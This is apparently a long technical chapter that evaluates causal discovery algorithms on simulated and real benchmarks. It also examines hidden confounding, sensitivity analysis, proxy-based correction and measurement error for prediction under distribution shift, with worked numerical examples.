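Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, ran several algorithms on data simulated from ALARM, a standard network of 37 variables and 46 arrows for monitoring intensive-care patients. PC, which could hold at most four variables fixed, made 12 errors with 1,000 rows and nine with 10,000. With 10,000 rows, GES made five errors and NOTEARS four. Gaps this small may be partly due to chance, since on the smaller Asia network PC made one error with 1,000 rows and two with 10,000.

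Nine of PC's 12 errors on ALARM with 1,000 rows were in two groups of closely related variables. One group was a chain of ventilator settings and readings that almost determine each other. The other three errors were at blood pressure, blood oxygen and cardiac output. The study suggests that variables with several parents are harder, but it doesn't establish that the limit of four variables held fixed at once was the reason. Cheng and colleagues blame that limit because each of these three variables has at least three parents, but three parents are within the limit. Two of the three errors were also missing links, which fits weak tests better than a limit that leaves too many links in place.

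### Letting experts choose the order of the tests

Expert knowledge could compensate for weak data, but using it as a fixed rule is risky. If an expert wrongly forbids an arrow from inherited risk to diabetes, the algorithm cannot restore it, however much data it has. Guess2Graph, by Hiremath and colleagues, avoids this risk by using an expert's guesses only to order its tests.

The order of the tests matters because PC draws the variables it holds fixed from those still linked to the pair it is testing. Each false link adds combinations to try, and a real link survives only if every test detects it. Suppose each test has an independent 5% chance of missing a real link. The link then survives 81% of the time with two other neighbours (four combinations), but only 44% of the time with four (16 combinations). Guess2Graph first tests the links that the expert doubts. If the expert is right,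 this removes the false links early, so the real ones go through fewer tests.

Hiremath and colleagues built two versions. PC-Guess keeps PC's fixed schedule of trying small combinations before large ones, and improved performance by at most 5%. gPC-Guess changes the schedule to give the expert's guesses more influence, and improved performance by up to 30% when the expert was accurate. The schedule can change the result. In the three-variable chain, PC would not have made eye damage a parent if it had tested weight and eye damage with diabetes fixed before testing them with nothing fixed.

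With enough data, both versions find the right equivalence class however bad the expert is, provided that PC's assumptions hold. With limited data, gPC-Guess is proven to improve on the same algorithm without guesses only if the expert does better than random guessing. An expert who does worse can reduce accuracy, and even a perfect expert cannot correct for hidden confounders, which the proofs assume are absent.

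## How discovery algorithms score on real data

The proofs behind discovery algorithms assume conditions that real data rarely meet. Researchers can learn how often the arrows are right only by running the algorithms on a system whose causal graph they already know, and few such systems exist. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences. Only 62% of the papers used any real data, and 35% of those relied on a single real dataset, a set of protein measurements from 2005.

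### How to read a score

Precision is the share of an algorithm's arrows that are real, and recall is the share of the real arrows that it finds. Researchers often combine the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Another common score, the structural Hamming distance (SHD), is the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows, so lower is better.

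An algorithm can score well on the whole graph and still get the target's parents wrong. Suppose a graph has 25 arrows, and an algorithm finds all 25 links but reverses two. Its precision and recall are both 92%. If the target has two parents and two effects, and the reversed arrows are one from a parent and one to an effect, the algorithm lists one real parent and one effect as the target's parents.

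Scores also need a comparison with chance. An empty graph has an SHD equal to the number of real arrows, and some algorithms do worse than that. Arrows drawn at random have an expected precision equal to the share of possible arrows that are real. That share is 15% in a graph with 11 variables and 17 arrows, but only 3% in one with 39 variables and 42 arrows, so the same precision can be close to chance on one dataset and well above it on another.

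### How simulated data can give the answer away

A typical simulation draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight and adds noise to every variable. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, noticed that variance in such data tends to grow along the causal order. If A affects B with weight $w$, and B has no other causes, then

$$\text{Var}(B) = w^2\,\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(\text{noise in } B).$$

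B therefore has a higher variance than A whenever the absolute value of $w$ is above 1, and often when it is below 1. Simulations commonly draw weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of these values exceed 1. In simulations by Reisach and colleagues, the variable at the end of a causal path had a higher variance than the one at the start more than 94% of the time.

The researchers then wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and keeps the useful predictors as parents. On raw simulated data, it did as well as NOTEARS, the continuous optimisation method. After they rescaled all variables to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse, and the naive algorithm did no better than one that orders the variables randomly. An algorithm that reverses an arrow because of rescaling is not detecting causes, since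 rescaling does not change causal relationships. For example, recording weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its variance by a million but leaves its causes and effects the same.

PC and similar methods do not depend on the variables' units. Rescaling simulated data does not remove all information about the causal order, because correlations between neighbours in a simulated chain also tend to grow along that order. On the real protein data, variance increased along only 57% of the causal paths, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a method that relies on increasing variance would gain little.

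This is a reason to doubt NOTEARS's good result in the ALARM simulations described earlier, where it made fewer errors than PC. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, ran both on another simulation of ALARM after rescaling the variables. NOTEARS had an F1 of 0.53 and PC had 0.75. The two simulations also differ in other ways, so variance may not fully explain the change in results.

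### The Sachs protein network

Many papers rely on the Sachs dataset, which records the levels of 11 proteins and lipids in individual immune cells under several experimental conditions. Its usual reference graph has 17 arrows.

A review by Brouillard and colleagues, including Karen Sachs, who led the original study, warns that this reference graph is not definitive. It doesn't fully match the one in the original paper, often leaves out feedback loops, and varies between studies. Published results have also stopped improving at an SHD of about 12, only five better than an empty graph.

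Blöbaum and colleagues compared 19 methods on 853 cells in which the measured proteins had not been manipulated. PC, GES and GRaSP (a score-based method that searches over orderings of the variables) each found eight of the 17 links and no false ones, but left six of the eight undirected and reversed the other two. Each had an SHD of 17, the same as an empty graph. FoundCause, a neural network the researchers trained on simulated data to output causal graphs, found nine links and got one direction right.

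The algorithms were good at finding which molecules are linked (a randomly chosen pair is linked only 31% of the time) but worse than a coin toss at finding the direction of the links. Either something in the cells causes systematic errors or some of the reference arrows are wrong, and the scores can't show which.

The same study also simulated data from the 17-arrow reference graph. A method called SCORE had an F1 of 0.94 on the simulated cells and 0.20 on the real ones. FoundCause's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.08. Some of the drop may be due to errors in the reference graph, since the simulated cells fit it by construction and the real cells may not.

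When the researchers added cells from the experimental conditions, for a total of 7,466, the number of links PC found rose from eight to 11, but the number of false arrows rose from none to 13. Pooling the conditions probably explains many of the false arrows. A treatment that changes two molecules makes them vary together across the pooled data, just as a hidden confounder would.

Experiments can be a more useful check on the answers. CausalBench is a large benchmark of single-cell data from experiments in which scientists disturbed genes and recorded how the cells responded. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, point out that designed interventions like these differ from the rare, unplanned events in ordinary records. Like drug trials, such experiments can confirm that a gene is a cause but not that it is a parent (a direct cause),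 since its effect may run through other genes. Fewer than 10% of the papers reviewed by Brouillard and colleagues tested results against interventions.

### Devices with known wiring

Engineers know the causal graph of a machine they have built. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) introduced two such machines for testing algorithms, a computer-controlled wind tunnel and a computer-controlled light tunnel. In the light tunnel, a coloured light source shines through two polarising filters, with sensors before, between and after them. The light tunnel records 41 variables, and an experimenter can set 32 of them, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

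Blöbaum and colleagues used 20 of the variables, with 39 arrows between them, and 10,000 measurements taken while the settings changed at random. GRaSP found 21 of the 39 links and directed 19 of them, all correctly, but it also added eight false arrows. PC found 11 links and directed nine of them, eight wrongly. Its SHD was 44, worse than the 39 an empty graph would score. Both algorithms assumed linear relationships, so that assumption alone can't explain the gap. A user without the reference graph would have had two contradictory graphs.

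*Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (2024) looked for the parents of a single light-intensity reading in the tunnel by testing all 512 subsets of nine candidate features. The search returned the red and green settings of the light source and three readings of visible light. The settings are plausible parents, but the readings are probably stand-ins for the light itself, because a sensor responds to light without changing what reaches the other sensors.

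### Many methods on 14 datasets

The full comparison by Blöbaum and colleagues covered 14 datasets, eight simulated and six real. The real ones were the light tunnel data, two versions of the Sachs data, and three sets of response times from PetShop, an online shop made up of about 40 software services. When one service calls another, a delay in the called service slows the caller, so the causal graph follows from the software's design.

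FoundCause had the best average F1 across all 14 datasets (0.531), narrowly ahead of GRaSP (0.516). The order changes when their results on simulated and real data are considered separately.

| Method | Average F1, eight simulated datasets | Average F1, six real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| GRaSP | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GES | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| TabCausal-v2 (a pretrained neural network) | 0.57 | 0.43 |
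| PC | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Linking every pair with a correlation above 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

All the methods did worse on real data and lost most of their advantage over simple correlation. The correlation rule can't determine the direction of a link, so the scoring counts each of its links as two arrows, one of them always wrong. The differences among the leading methods mean little here, because the six real datasets come from only three systems. No method had the top score on every dataset, and FoundCause and GRaSP each had it on three of the 14.

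FoundCause was generally weaker at identifying the direction of links than at finding the links themselves, with an average F1 of 0.53 for arrows and 0.71 for links. In a separate test of direction on 102 real pairs of variables, where one variable in each pair was known to cause the other, it got 76.5% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving less weight to near-duplicate pairs reduced this to 68.4%, slightly below the best specialised method, at 69.8%.

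FoundCause's average F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.34 when the researchers removed 30% of the values in about half the columns, choosing which to remove based on the other columns. The score of CDFM, a competing network, barely changed.

### CauFin: corporate actions and company accounts

Jonnalagedda and colleagues' CauFin benchmark is closer than the protein and light-sensor data to the survey and business records that most people want to predict from. It covers 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. The possible causes are 71 kinds of action that companies report to the regulator, such as taking on debt or appointing a director. The possible effects are 11 items from company accounts, such as revenue and cash flow.

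Three annotators used their accounting knowledge, without seeing the data, to judge whether each action directly affects each item. The final labels were 222 direct pairs, 429 not direct and 130 uncertain. Scoring excludes the uncertain pairs, which leaves 651. The annotators' agreement was 0.60 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs labeled not direct but on only 95 of the 222 labeled direct, so the direct labels are less reliable.

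The main score, AUROC, compares each item that an action directly affects with each item that the same action doesn't directly affect. It is the share of these comparisons in which a method ranks the directly affected item higher. Guessing would normally give 0.5, but two checks showed that this is the wrong baseline here.

For the first check, the researchers moved each company's actions to the wrong dates, at least five quarters away. A simple test of whether an item changes after an action still scored 0.538, because companies that take certain actions differ from other companies regardless of the date. With the right dates it scored 0.658, so the data contain some information about direct effects. The second check used no company data and scored each pair by how often the annotators had called the same item a direct effect of other actions. It reached 0.860.

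The table therefore also shows how much higher each method scores with the right dates than with the wrong ones, and how well it ranks the actions that might affect a given item. Knowing which items are often affected doesn't raise the score in the last column, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Method | Score within action | Excess over wrong dates | Score within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal LiNGAM | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
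| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| VAR Granger | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |
| Plain cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |

PCMCI+ is a version of PC for time series, and two of the other methods are based on NOTEARS. LiNGAM infers direction from non-Gaussian noise, while VAR Granger and MiTCD test whether one variable's past helps to predict another. Cross-correlation correlates an action with an item one to four quarters later and averages over companies. It beat all six discovery methods on every measure, although within items its lead over VAR Granger could be due to chance. The researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the labels, so the figures are upper bounds. A seventh discovery method, which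 allows for hidden confounders, never identified a direct pair as causal and attributed almost every link it kept to a hidden common cause.

A further test used the experts' graph for the algorithms' hardest task, separating direct from indirect pairs. If that graph is right and complete, an action that isn't a parent of an item should become unrelated to it once the item's parents are held fixed. The researchers therefore expected direct and indirect pairs to separate when they held the experts' parents fixed for items that measure flows, such as income. Instead, the score within actions fell from 0.647 to 0.533, and it also fell in three other versions of the data. Between 64% and 83% of the previously detectable false associations remained detectable.

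Some of the difficulty lies in the data. Forty of the 71 actions are too rare for a simple test to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 132 of the 222 direct pairs involve those actions. The typical action also occurs in the same quarter as another action by the same company 89% of the time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Neither problem explains why the false associations persist, but parents missing from the experts' graph, hidden common causes and the limits of the tests could all contribute.

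Jonnalagedda and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. The labels are judgements about accounting mechanisms that have not been confirmed by experiment, and the graph may be incomplete or wrong. The panel excludes companies that entered or left the market during the period. A language model extracted the actions from the filings, and the data record whether an action occurred but not its size. The quarterly data also don't show the order of events within a quarter. Two of the methods were too slow to run without restrictions. The researchers say that other procedures or assumptions may recover more.

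### Whether the same algorithm gives the same graph twice

Most users have no reference graph, but they can check whether a small change alters the graph an algorithm returns. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) did this for 23 datasets about software, using PC, FCI, GES and LiNGAM. They measured the overlap between two graphs as the number of arrows they share divided by the number that appear in either.

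When two randomly chosen algorithms ran on the same data, the median overlap between their graphs was 0.25. Hulse and colleagues take this to mean that one algorithm usually misses three quarters of the other's arrows. That interpretation is too pessimistic if the graphs are about the same size. Two graphs with 20 arrows each and an overlap of 0.25 share eight of their 32 distinct arrows, so each lacks 60% of the other's.

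Even with the algorithm fixed, the graphs changed a great deal. PC's graphs for successive releases of the same program nearly always had an overlap below 0.5, and its graphs for different programs had an overlap between 0.19 and 0.37. In PC's graph for one release of a program called Ant, longer code caused bugs, but in its graph for an earlier release the direction was reversed, so code length would have been on the list of parents for predicting bugs in only one of the two releases. Changing PC's significance threshold or dropping 10% of the rows could also produce very different graphs.

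Some of these differences may be real, since programs and releases differ, and many of the datasets had only a few hundred rows for about 20 variables. That doesn't explain differences between two runs on nearly the same rows. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because an algorithm with a false assumption can make the same mistake every time.

### How many supposed parents are real

Each arrow in a graph marks one variable as a parent of another. If each variable is treated as the target in turn, the precision of the arrows equals the share of all listed parents that are real. Blöbaum and colleagues report enough detail to count FoundCause's correct and incorrect arrows on the six real datasets.

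| Data | Real parents | Listed parents | Correct | Actually an effect | No direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel | 39 | 36 | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| PetShop, high traffic | 42 | 26 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| PetShop, low traffic | 43 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| PetShop, changing traffic | 43 | 28 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Sachs, undisturbed cells | 17 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Sachs, all cells | 17 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 201 | 129 | 61 | 29 | 39 |

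Of the listed parents, 47% are real and 22% are direct effects of the target. Mistaking an effect for a parent can make worst-case error unlimited. The lists also omit 70% of the real parents. If a target has three parents and the algorithm has an independent 30% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 3% of the time. GRaSP did no better on the same data. Of the 194 arrows it directed, 68 were right and 23 were reversed.

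These rates are rough, since they come from three systems and one of the reference graphs is in doubt. They are also not directly comparable with the 20% starting estimate for causes that only observational studies support, because some of the 39 variables without a direct link may be indirect causes. Still, a parent list from an algorithm alone is probably wrong in several places.

Discovery algorithms are better at finding links than at directing them, but other knowledge can often supply the direction. If someone knew the time order of the variables, they could correct the 29 reversed arrows, and 70% of the 129 links would then be correct arrows. Algorithms can also do very well when their assumptions hold. On 2,000 rows from the rescaled ALARM simulation, where every relationship is linear and no variables are hidden, GRaSP found all 46 links, drew no false ones and correctly directed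 all but four, which it left undirected. GRaSP's directions were also right for the light tunnel, but there the experimenters varied the settings independently of each other, much as in a designed experiment, and ordinary records seldom contain that kind of variation.

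## Checking for causes that nobody measured

A predictor can fail in a new domain even if every feature it uses is a true cause of the target. This happens when a hidden confounder of the target and one of those features changes between domains.

### A correct list that fails

Suppose that U is how well-off someone's childhood home was, X is schooling and Y is health in middle age, all on convenient scales:

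$$X = U + \eta, \qquad Y = X + U + \varepsilon.$$

U and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody recorded U. X is the only direct cause of Y in the data, so a list of causes that contains just X has no false entry. An extra unit of schooling (X) improves health (Y) by 1, but ordinary regression gives X a weight of 1.5 because people with more schooling also tend to come from better-off homes.

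The data may also contain a proxy W for U, such as the size of the childhood home. W equals U plus noise of variance 1. It doesn't cause Y, but a regression on X and W gives X a weight of 4/3 and W a weight of 1/3. The table shows the mean squared error of three predictors in training and after four changes.

| Predictor | Training | U's mean moves to 4 | Someone sets X to 4 | U stops affecting X | W reads 4 too high |
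|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True causal coefficient, 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Regression on X | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Regression on X and W | 1.33 | 3.11 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.11 |

Moving U's mean to 4 raises schooling by 4 and health by 8, with half of the health gain coming through schooling and half directly from U. The true coefficient accounts only for the half that comes through schooling. The regression's surplus weight of 0.5 accounts for part of the rest, and adding the proxy accounts for more. If a law instead sets everyone's schooling to 4, childhoods don't change, and the surplus weight makes the regression overpredict the improvement in health by 2.

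If U's mean shifts by $m$, the errors are $2 + m^2$ for the true coefficient, $1.5 + m^2/4$ for the regression on X and $1.33 + m^2/9$ with the proxy, so the true coefficient has the largest error at every size of shift. If someone sets X to a value $x$, the errors are, in the same order, 2, $2 + x^2/4$ and $1.56 + x^2/9$, so the true coefficient has the smallest error once $x$ is more than 2 away from its training average. The true coefficient is therefore the right choice when a large change acts on the listed cause itself, but not when the confounder changes.

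This doesn't contradict the worst-case guarantee, which covers interventions on the features. In a model of only the measured variables, U is part of Y's noise. When U's mean changes, the noise distribution changes too, so the third requirement (an unchanged mechanism for Y) no longer holds.

Few analysts know the true coefficient, because ordinary regression doesn't recover it. In practice, they choose whether to add the proxy to the regression. In this example, adding it reduces the error after every change except a change to the proxy itself.

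### Confounding as the reason that extra features help

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden confounding explains why models with all features often do better in new domains than models with only causal ones. Their theory measures information in bits: $I(A;B)$ is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let E be the domain, $\phi(X)$ a model's internal summary of the features and $\hat{Y}$ its prediction. Their main theorem covers a confounder that shifts between domains, with features that are either all causes or all effects of Y:

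$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\phi(X);Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X);Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The first term on the right measures how informative the features are within a domain, and the second measures the information that the prediction doesn't use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each domain instead of a single relationship for all domains.

The theorem does not hold in general. Its proof combines two inequalities that can both be true only if both are equalities, which requires the features to be as informative within a domain as in the pooled data. The schooling example is a counterexample. If there are many domains and their means for U have a variance of 1, X carries 1 bit of information about Y within a domain but 1.29 bits in the pooled data, because X also carries information about the domain.

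The advice can still be good. In one of their simulations, Y rose with X in every domain, but a regression on the pooled data found that Y fell as X rose (an example of Simpson's paradox). Adding summaries of each domain, such as its average X, recovered the right direction. This also works in the schooling example, where adding half of the domain's average X to $1.5X$ gives a predictor whose error is 1.5 no matter where U's mean moves.

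But suppose something unrelated to childhood raises everyone's schooling by 4. The distribution of X is then the same as when U's mean moves to 4, but this predictor's error is 17.5. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for choosing features. If two shifts produce the same feature distribution but the best choice of features differs between them, no rule based on features alone can choose correctly under both.

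Reddy and colleagues also offer a theorem that adding a proxy for the confounder should increase the information within domains and reduce concept shift, $I(Y;E \mid X)$, which is how much knowing the domain still helps predict Y once the features are known. In the schooling example, moving U's mean to 4 changes the best prediction by 2 given X alone, but by only 1.33 given both X and W. This fits their simulations, where the error in new domains fell as they added up to 20 proxies, and a single proxy helped more when it was less noisy.

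### What the real data establish

Reddy and colleagues then estimated four kinds of shift in eight real datasets, on subjects such as income, hospital readmission and diabetes. They measured how strongly the domain was related to the features, to the target, to the features given the target, and to the target given the features (concept shift). All four were above zero in every dataset, which they took as a sign of hidden confounding.

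Their concept-shift figures can't be right. The targets are yes-or-no labels, so knowing the domain can supply at most 1 bit about them, yet seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The four quantities also have to satisfy

$$I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y) - I(X;E).$$

For diabetes, the other three estimates imply a concept shift of 0.06, compared with the reported 2.13. The paper's nearest-neighbour estimator may be unsuited to data that mix categories with continuous measurements. A significance test against zero can't rule this out, because an estimator that is always too high would pass it. With the implied figures, concept shift is within about 0.05 of the shift in the target on all eight datasets, so the main theorem could be roughly right for these data even though it doesn't hold in general.

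Even accurate estimates above zero would not show that a confounder exists, because one unmeasured variable could change the features while another changes the target. The domain could also affect the target directly, as when states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for possible confounders. Its suggestions, such as stress and diet for hypertension, are plausible, but the prompt was worded as if confounders existed.

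The table gives the average percentage accuracy in new domains for the feature sets that Nastl and Hardt defined. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training domain, and IRM and VREx penalise differences between domains.

| Method | Causal | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
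| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, using all features instead of only the causal ones raises accuracy by 7.1 points, but 6.8 of those points come from the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features lowers accuracy for three of the five methods. Some of the arguably causal features may be real parents, so the gain could come from adding measured causes that the causal list left out rather than from proxies for unmeasured causes.

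Another measure, sign consistency, is meant to link the theory to accuracy. Reddy and colleagues describe it as how often a quantity moves in the favourable direction when accuracy improves, but the formula in their appendix leaves out accuracy and counts only how often the quantity moves that way when features are added. Information within domains scored between 0.64 and 0.89, with XGBoost highest. Adding features can hardly reduce that information, so a high score is almost automatic. Concept shift scored between 0.89 and 0.94, but those scores rely on the same kind of estimate that gave impossible values.

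Two other predictions mostly failed. Adding informative features should strengthen the relation between features and domain, but this happened in only 19% to 36% of comparisons. It should also strengthen that relation conditional on the target, but the conditional relation weakened in 61% to 67% of comparisons. Both failures may have occurred because the model's internal summary loses information, which the theorem assumes it doesn't. The real data are compatible with hidden confounding but don't establish it as the cause.

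### Comparing domains for signs of confounding

The simplest check is to fit the same regression in each domain. In the schooling example, the slope is 1.5 everywhere, but the intercept rises by half of any increase in U's mean. Machlanski and colleagues apply this reasoning to the income data that Nastl and Hardt used, where place of birth and race are listed as causal but their relation to income varies a lot between domains. They take this variation as a sign of wrong labels or unmeasured confounders, though a change in the target's own mechanism would look the same.

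Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, propose a test that can distinguish between a confounder and a change in the target's mechanism. For one listed cause, it works as follows:

1. In each domain, fit a model that predicts the cause from the other features.
2. In each domain, fit a second model that predicts the target from the cause and the other features.
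3. Test whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across domains.

In the schooling example, the average of X in a domain is U's mean, $m$, and the intercept for Y is $m/2$, so the two rise and fall together. If health differed only because some states had better hospitals, the intercept for Y would vary independently of the average of X. In simulations without a confounder, comparing the regressions directly produced false alarms when mechanisms changed between domains. The new test is designed to avoid this problem.

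The test can find a confounder only if domains differ in the confounder's distribution or in how the confounder or other factors determine the listed cause. It also assumes that, without confounding, the mechanisms behind the cause and the target change independently, which could easily be false. For example, a rich state may both keep children in school longer and run better hospitals. The coefficients would then vary together even if no confounder operated within any state. The models must also have the right form, because fitting straight lines to curved relationships produced false alarms.

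Karlsson and Krijthe tried the test on records of American twin births, with states as domains and simulated treatments and outcomes. When they hid some of the five confounders, the test detected the hidden confounding more often than the alternatives did. When they hid none, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. In other simulations, adding domains improved detection more than adding people to each domain, so the test is better suited to data from 50 states than to data from five hospitals. In *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Reddy and Balasubramanian use changes between domains to estimate the strength of confounding as well as to detect it.

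### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Testing for confounding is not always possible, but an analyst can always suppose a confounder of a given strength and calculate the consequences. This is called sensitivity analysis. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a version for linear regression that Cinelli and Hazlett introduced in 2020. It expresses the confounder's strength as two shares: $R_X^2$, the share of the variation in X that the confounder explains, and $R_Y^2$, the share it explains of the variation in Y that remains after the regression on X. The error in X's weight is then

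$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1-R_X^2}} \times \frac{\text{SD of Y after the regression on X}}{\text{SD of X}}.$$

A robust causal claim is not evidence that the predictor is robust. In the schooling example, U explains half of the variation in X and a third of what remains in Y, which gives the bias of 0.5. A confounder would have to explain 79% of both to account for the whole weight of 1.5. If no measured background variable came close to that, an analyst could reasonably conclude that schooling affects health. But the predictor's error would still rise from 1.5 to 5.5 when U's mean moved to 4.

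A confounder's effect on predictions in a new domain depends on its strength multiplied by how much it differs between domains. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for applying a trial's result to another population. In the schooling example, U changes Y by 1 per unit when X stays fixed, and people with the same schooling have a U that is on average 2 higher in the new domain. The product is 2, and the error increases by its square, 4.

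*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) derives a similar limit on how far an estimate of a model's loss in a new domain can be off. The limit is the product of five factors. The analyst can calculate two from the data, which are how poorly the measured variables predict the loss and how much those variables differ between the domains. The analyst has to assume the other three, which are how much the hidden variables would improve the prediction of the loss, how much more they differ between the domains, and how closely these two are related. One way to choose plausible values is to treat a measured variable as hidden and calculate its strength. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) notes, for treatment effects, that an analyst can set the other parameters to their worst values but always has to assume a limit on the confounder's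 link to the treatment, because otherwise the possible bias is infinite.

For a yes-or-no target, *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) assumes that the odds in the new population are $e^{\eta}$ times the old odds for people with the same features, without describing the confounder. The range of $\eta$ is chosen from plausible values for how common the outcome is. Suppose a model correctly gives a group a 10% risk, and experts think the risk elsewhere could be as high as 20%. Then $\eta$ goes up to 0.81, and the mean squared error of the predicted probability rises from 0.09 to 0.17. Of that increase, 0.01 comes from the wrong prediction and 0.07 from the outcome being harder to predict at a 20% risk than at a 10% risk. The method needs no data on outcomes in the new population, but it assumes that the odds change by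 the same factor for everyone.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, so any association points to confounding or some other bias. The placebo in the Coronary Drug Project served as one.

The size of the childhood home is a natural negative control for schooling, since later schooling can't change it. In the example, the two have a correlation of 0.5, which comes entirely from U. This interpretation requires that the size of the home doesn't itself affect schooling, for instance by giving a child a quiet room to study in. The confounder that matters also has to affect the control. If childhood affluence didn't affect the size of the home, a correlation of zero wouldn't be evidence about affluence. Even a clear association doesn't show that the hidden variable affects the target, or by how much.

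### Using proxies to correct for a confounder

A proxy can do more than serve as an extra feature. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, describe a method that looks for a "bridge function" $h$ of the features and the proxy. Averaging $h$ over the proxy values of people with the same features has to give the best prediction from those features in every domain:

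$$E[Y \mid X = x, E = e] = \int h(x,w)\,p(w \mid x,e)\,dw.$$

In the schooling example, $h(x,w) = x + w$. A single training domain isn't enough to find it, because $h = 1.5x$ fits that domain equally well. If two domains have different means for U, $x + w$ is the only linear function that fits both. To predict in a new domain, the analyst needs data on X and W there but not on outcomes.

This gives an error of 1.5 when U's mean moves to 4, compared with 3.11 for an ordinary regression on X and W. When someone sets X to 4, the error is 2, the same as with the true coefficient. But if W reads 4 too high in the new domain, the error is 17.5, because the method treats the whole change in W as a change in U.

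The method assumes that only the distribution of U changes, that U's links to the features, the proxy and the target stay the same, and that the proxy is related to the features and the domain only through U. The proxy also has to distinguish every value of U, a condition called completeness. Rahiminasab and colleagues give the example of an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but can't tell some quality levels apart. They prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the training domains mix the levels the inspector can distinguish in sufficiently different proportions. They also assume, among other things, that any variation in the target that matters for prediction shows up as differences between those distinguishable levels, which no one can test directly. Their method had lower errors than earlier ones, but the data were synthetic or partly synthetic.

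Zuo and Wang use proxies more cautiously. Their method uses the training domains to learn when a proxy stops being reliable, then decides whether to keep the proxy in a new domain using only unlabelled data from that domain. The training domains must include some in which the proxy failed. In their main example, the hidden variable is a cause of the target and is unrelated to the measured cause. If the training data were undisturbed, the noise in the proxy has to triple before dropping the proxy improves predictions.

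In a test on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day treated as a domain, the method had an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for a regression on all four weather features. Invariant causal prediction returned an empty list every time, and its error was 47.4. A model that adjusted every weight to the day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4. On census data about income, the same kind of model was about as accurate as the others when it learned its own summary of each state. With a fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

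## Checking how well the causes were measured

A feature list may include blood pressure or income, but the data usually contain only measurements of them, such as a single cuff reading or the income someone reported in a survey. Even if the list includes every cause and nothing else, the predictor can fail in a new domain because the measurements differ from the true quantities.

### A noisy reading of a true cause

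Suppose T is the only cause of the target, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Y = T + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance 1. The data contain $W = T + U$ instead of T, where the error U has variance 0.25. Statisticians call such an error classical if it averages zero and is independent of the true value, the target and everything else in the model. The reliability ratio $\lambda$ is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, so an ordinary regression gives W a weight of 0.8, although the effect of T is 1. *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains why noise in a feature flattens the slope. The noise spreads out the readings while Y stays the same, and puts some people in the wrong order. Independent noise in the recorded target is less of a problem, because it adds to the measured error without biasing the weights.

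In the training domain, 0.8 is the best weight for W. A high reading usually reflects both a high T and an upward error, so the best guess of T is closer to the average than the reading is. The mean squared error of this predictor is

$$\text{MSE} = 0.04\,E[T^2] + 1 + 0.64\,\text{Var}(U),$$

which is 1.2 in training. With the same instrument, it rises to 1.32 if T's variance increases to 4, and to 2.2 if T's mean moves by 5. If T stays the same but the instrument's error variance increases to 1, it rises to 1.68.

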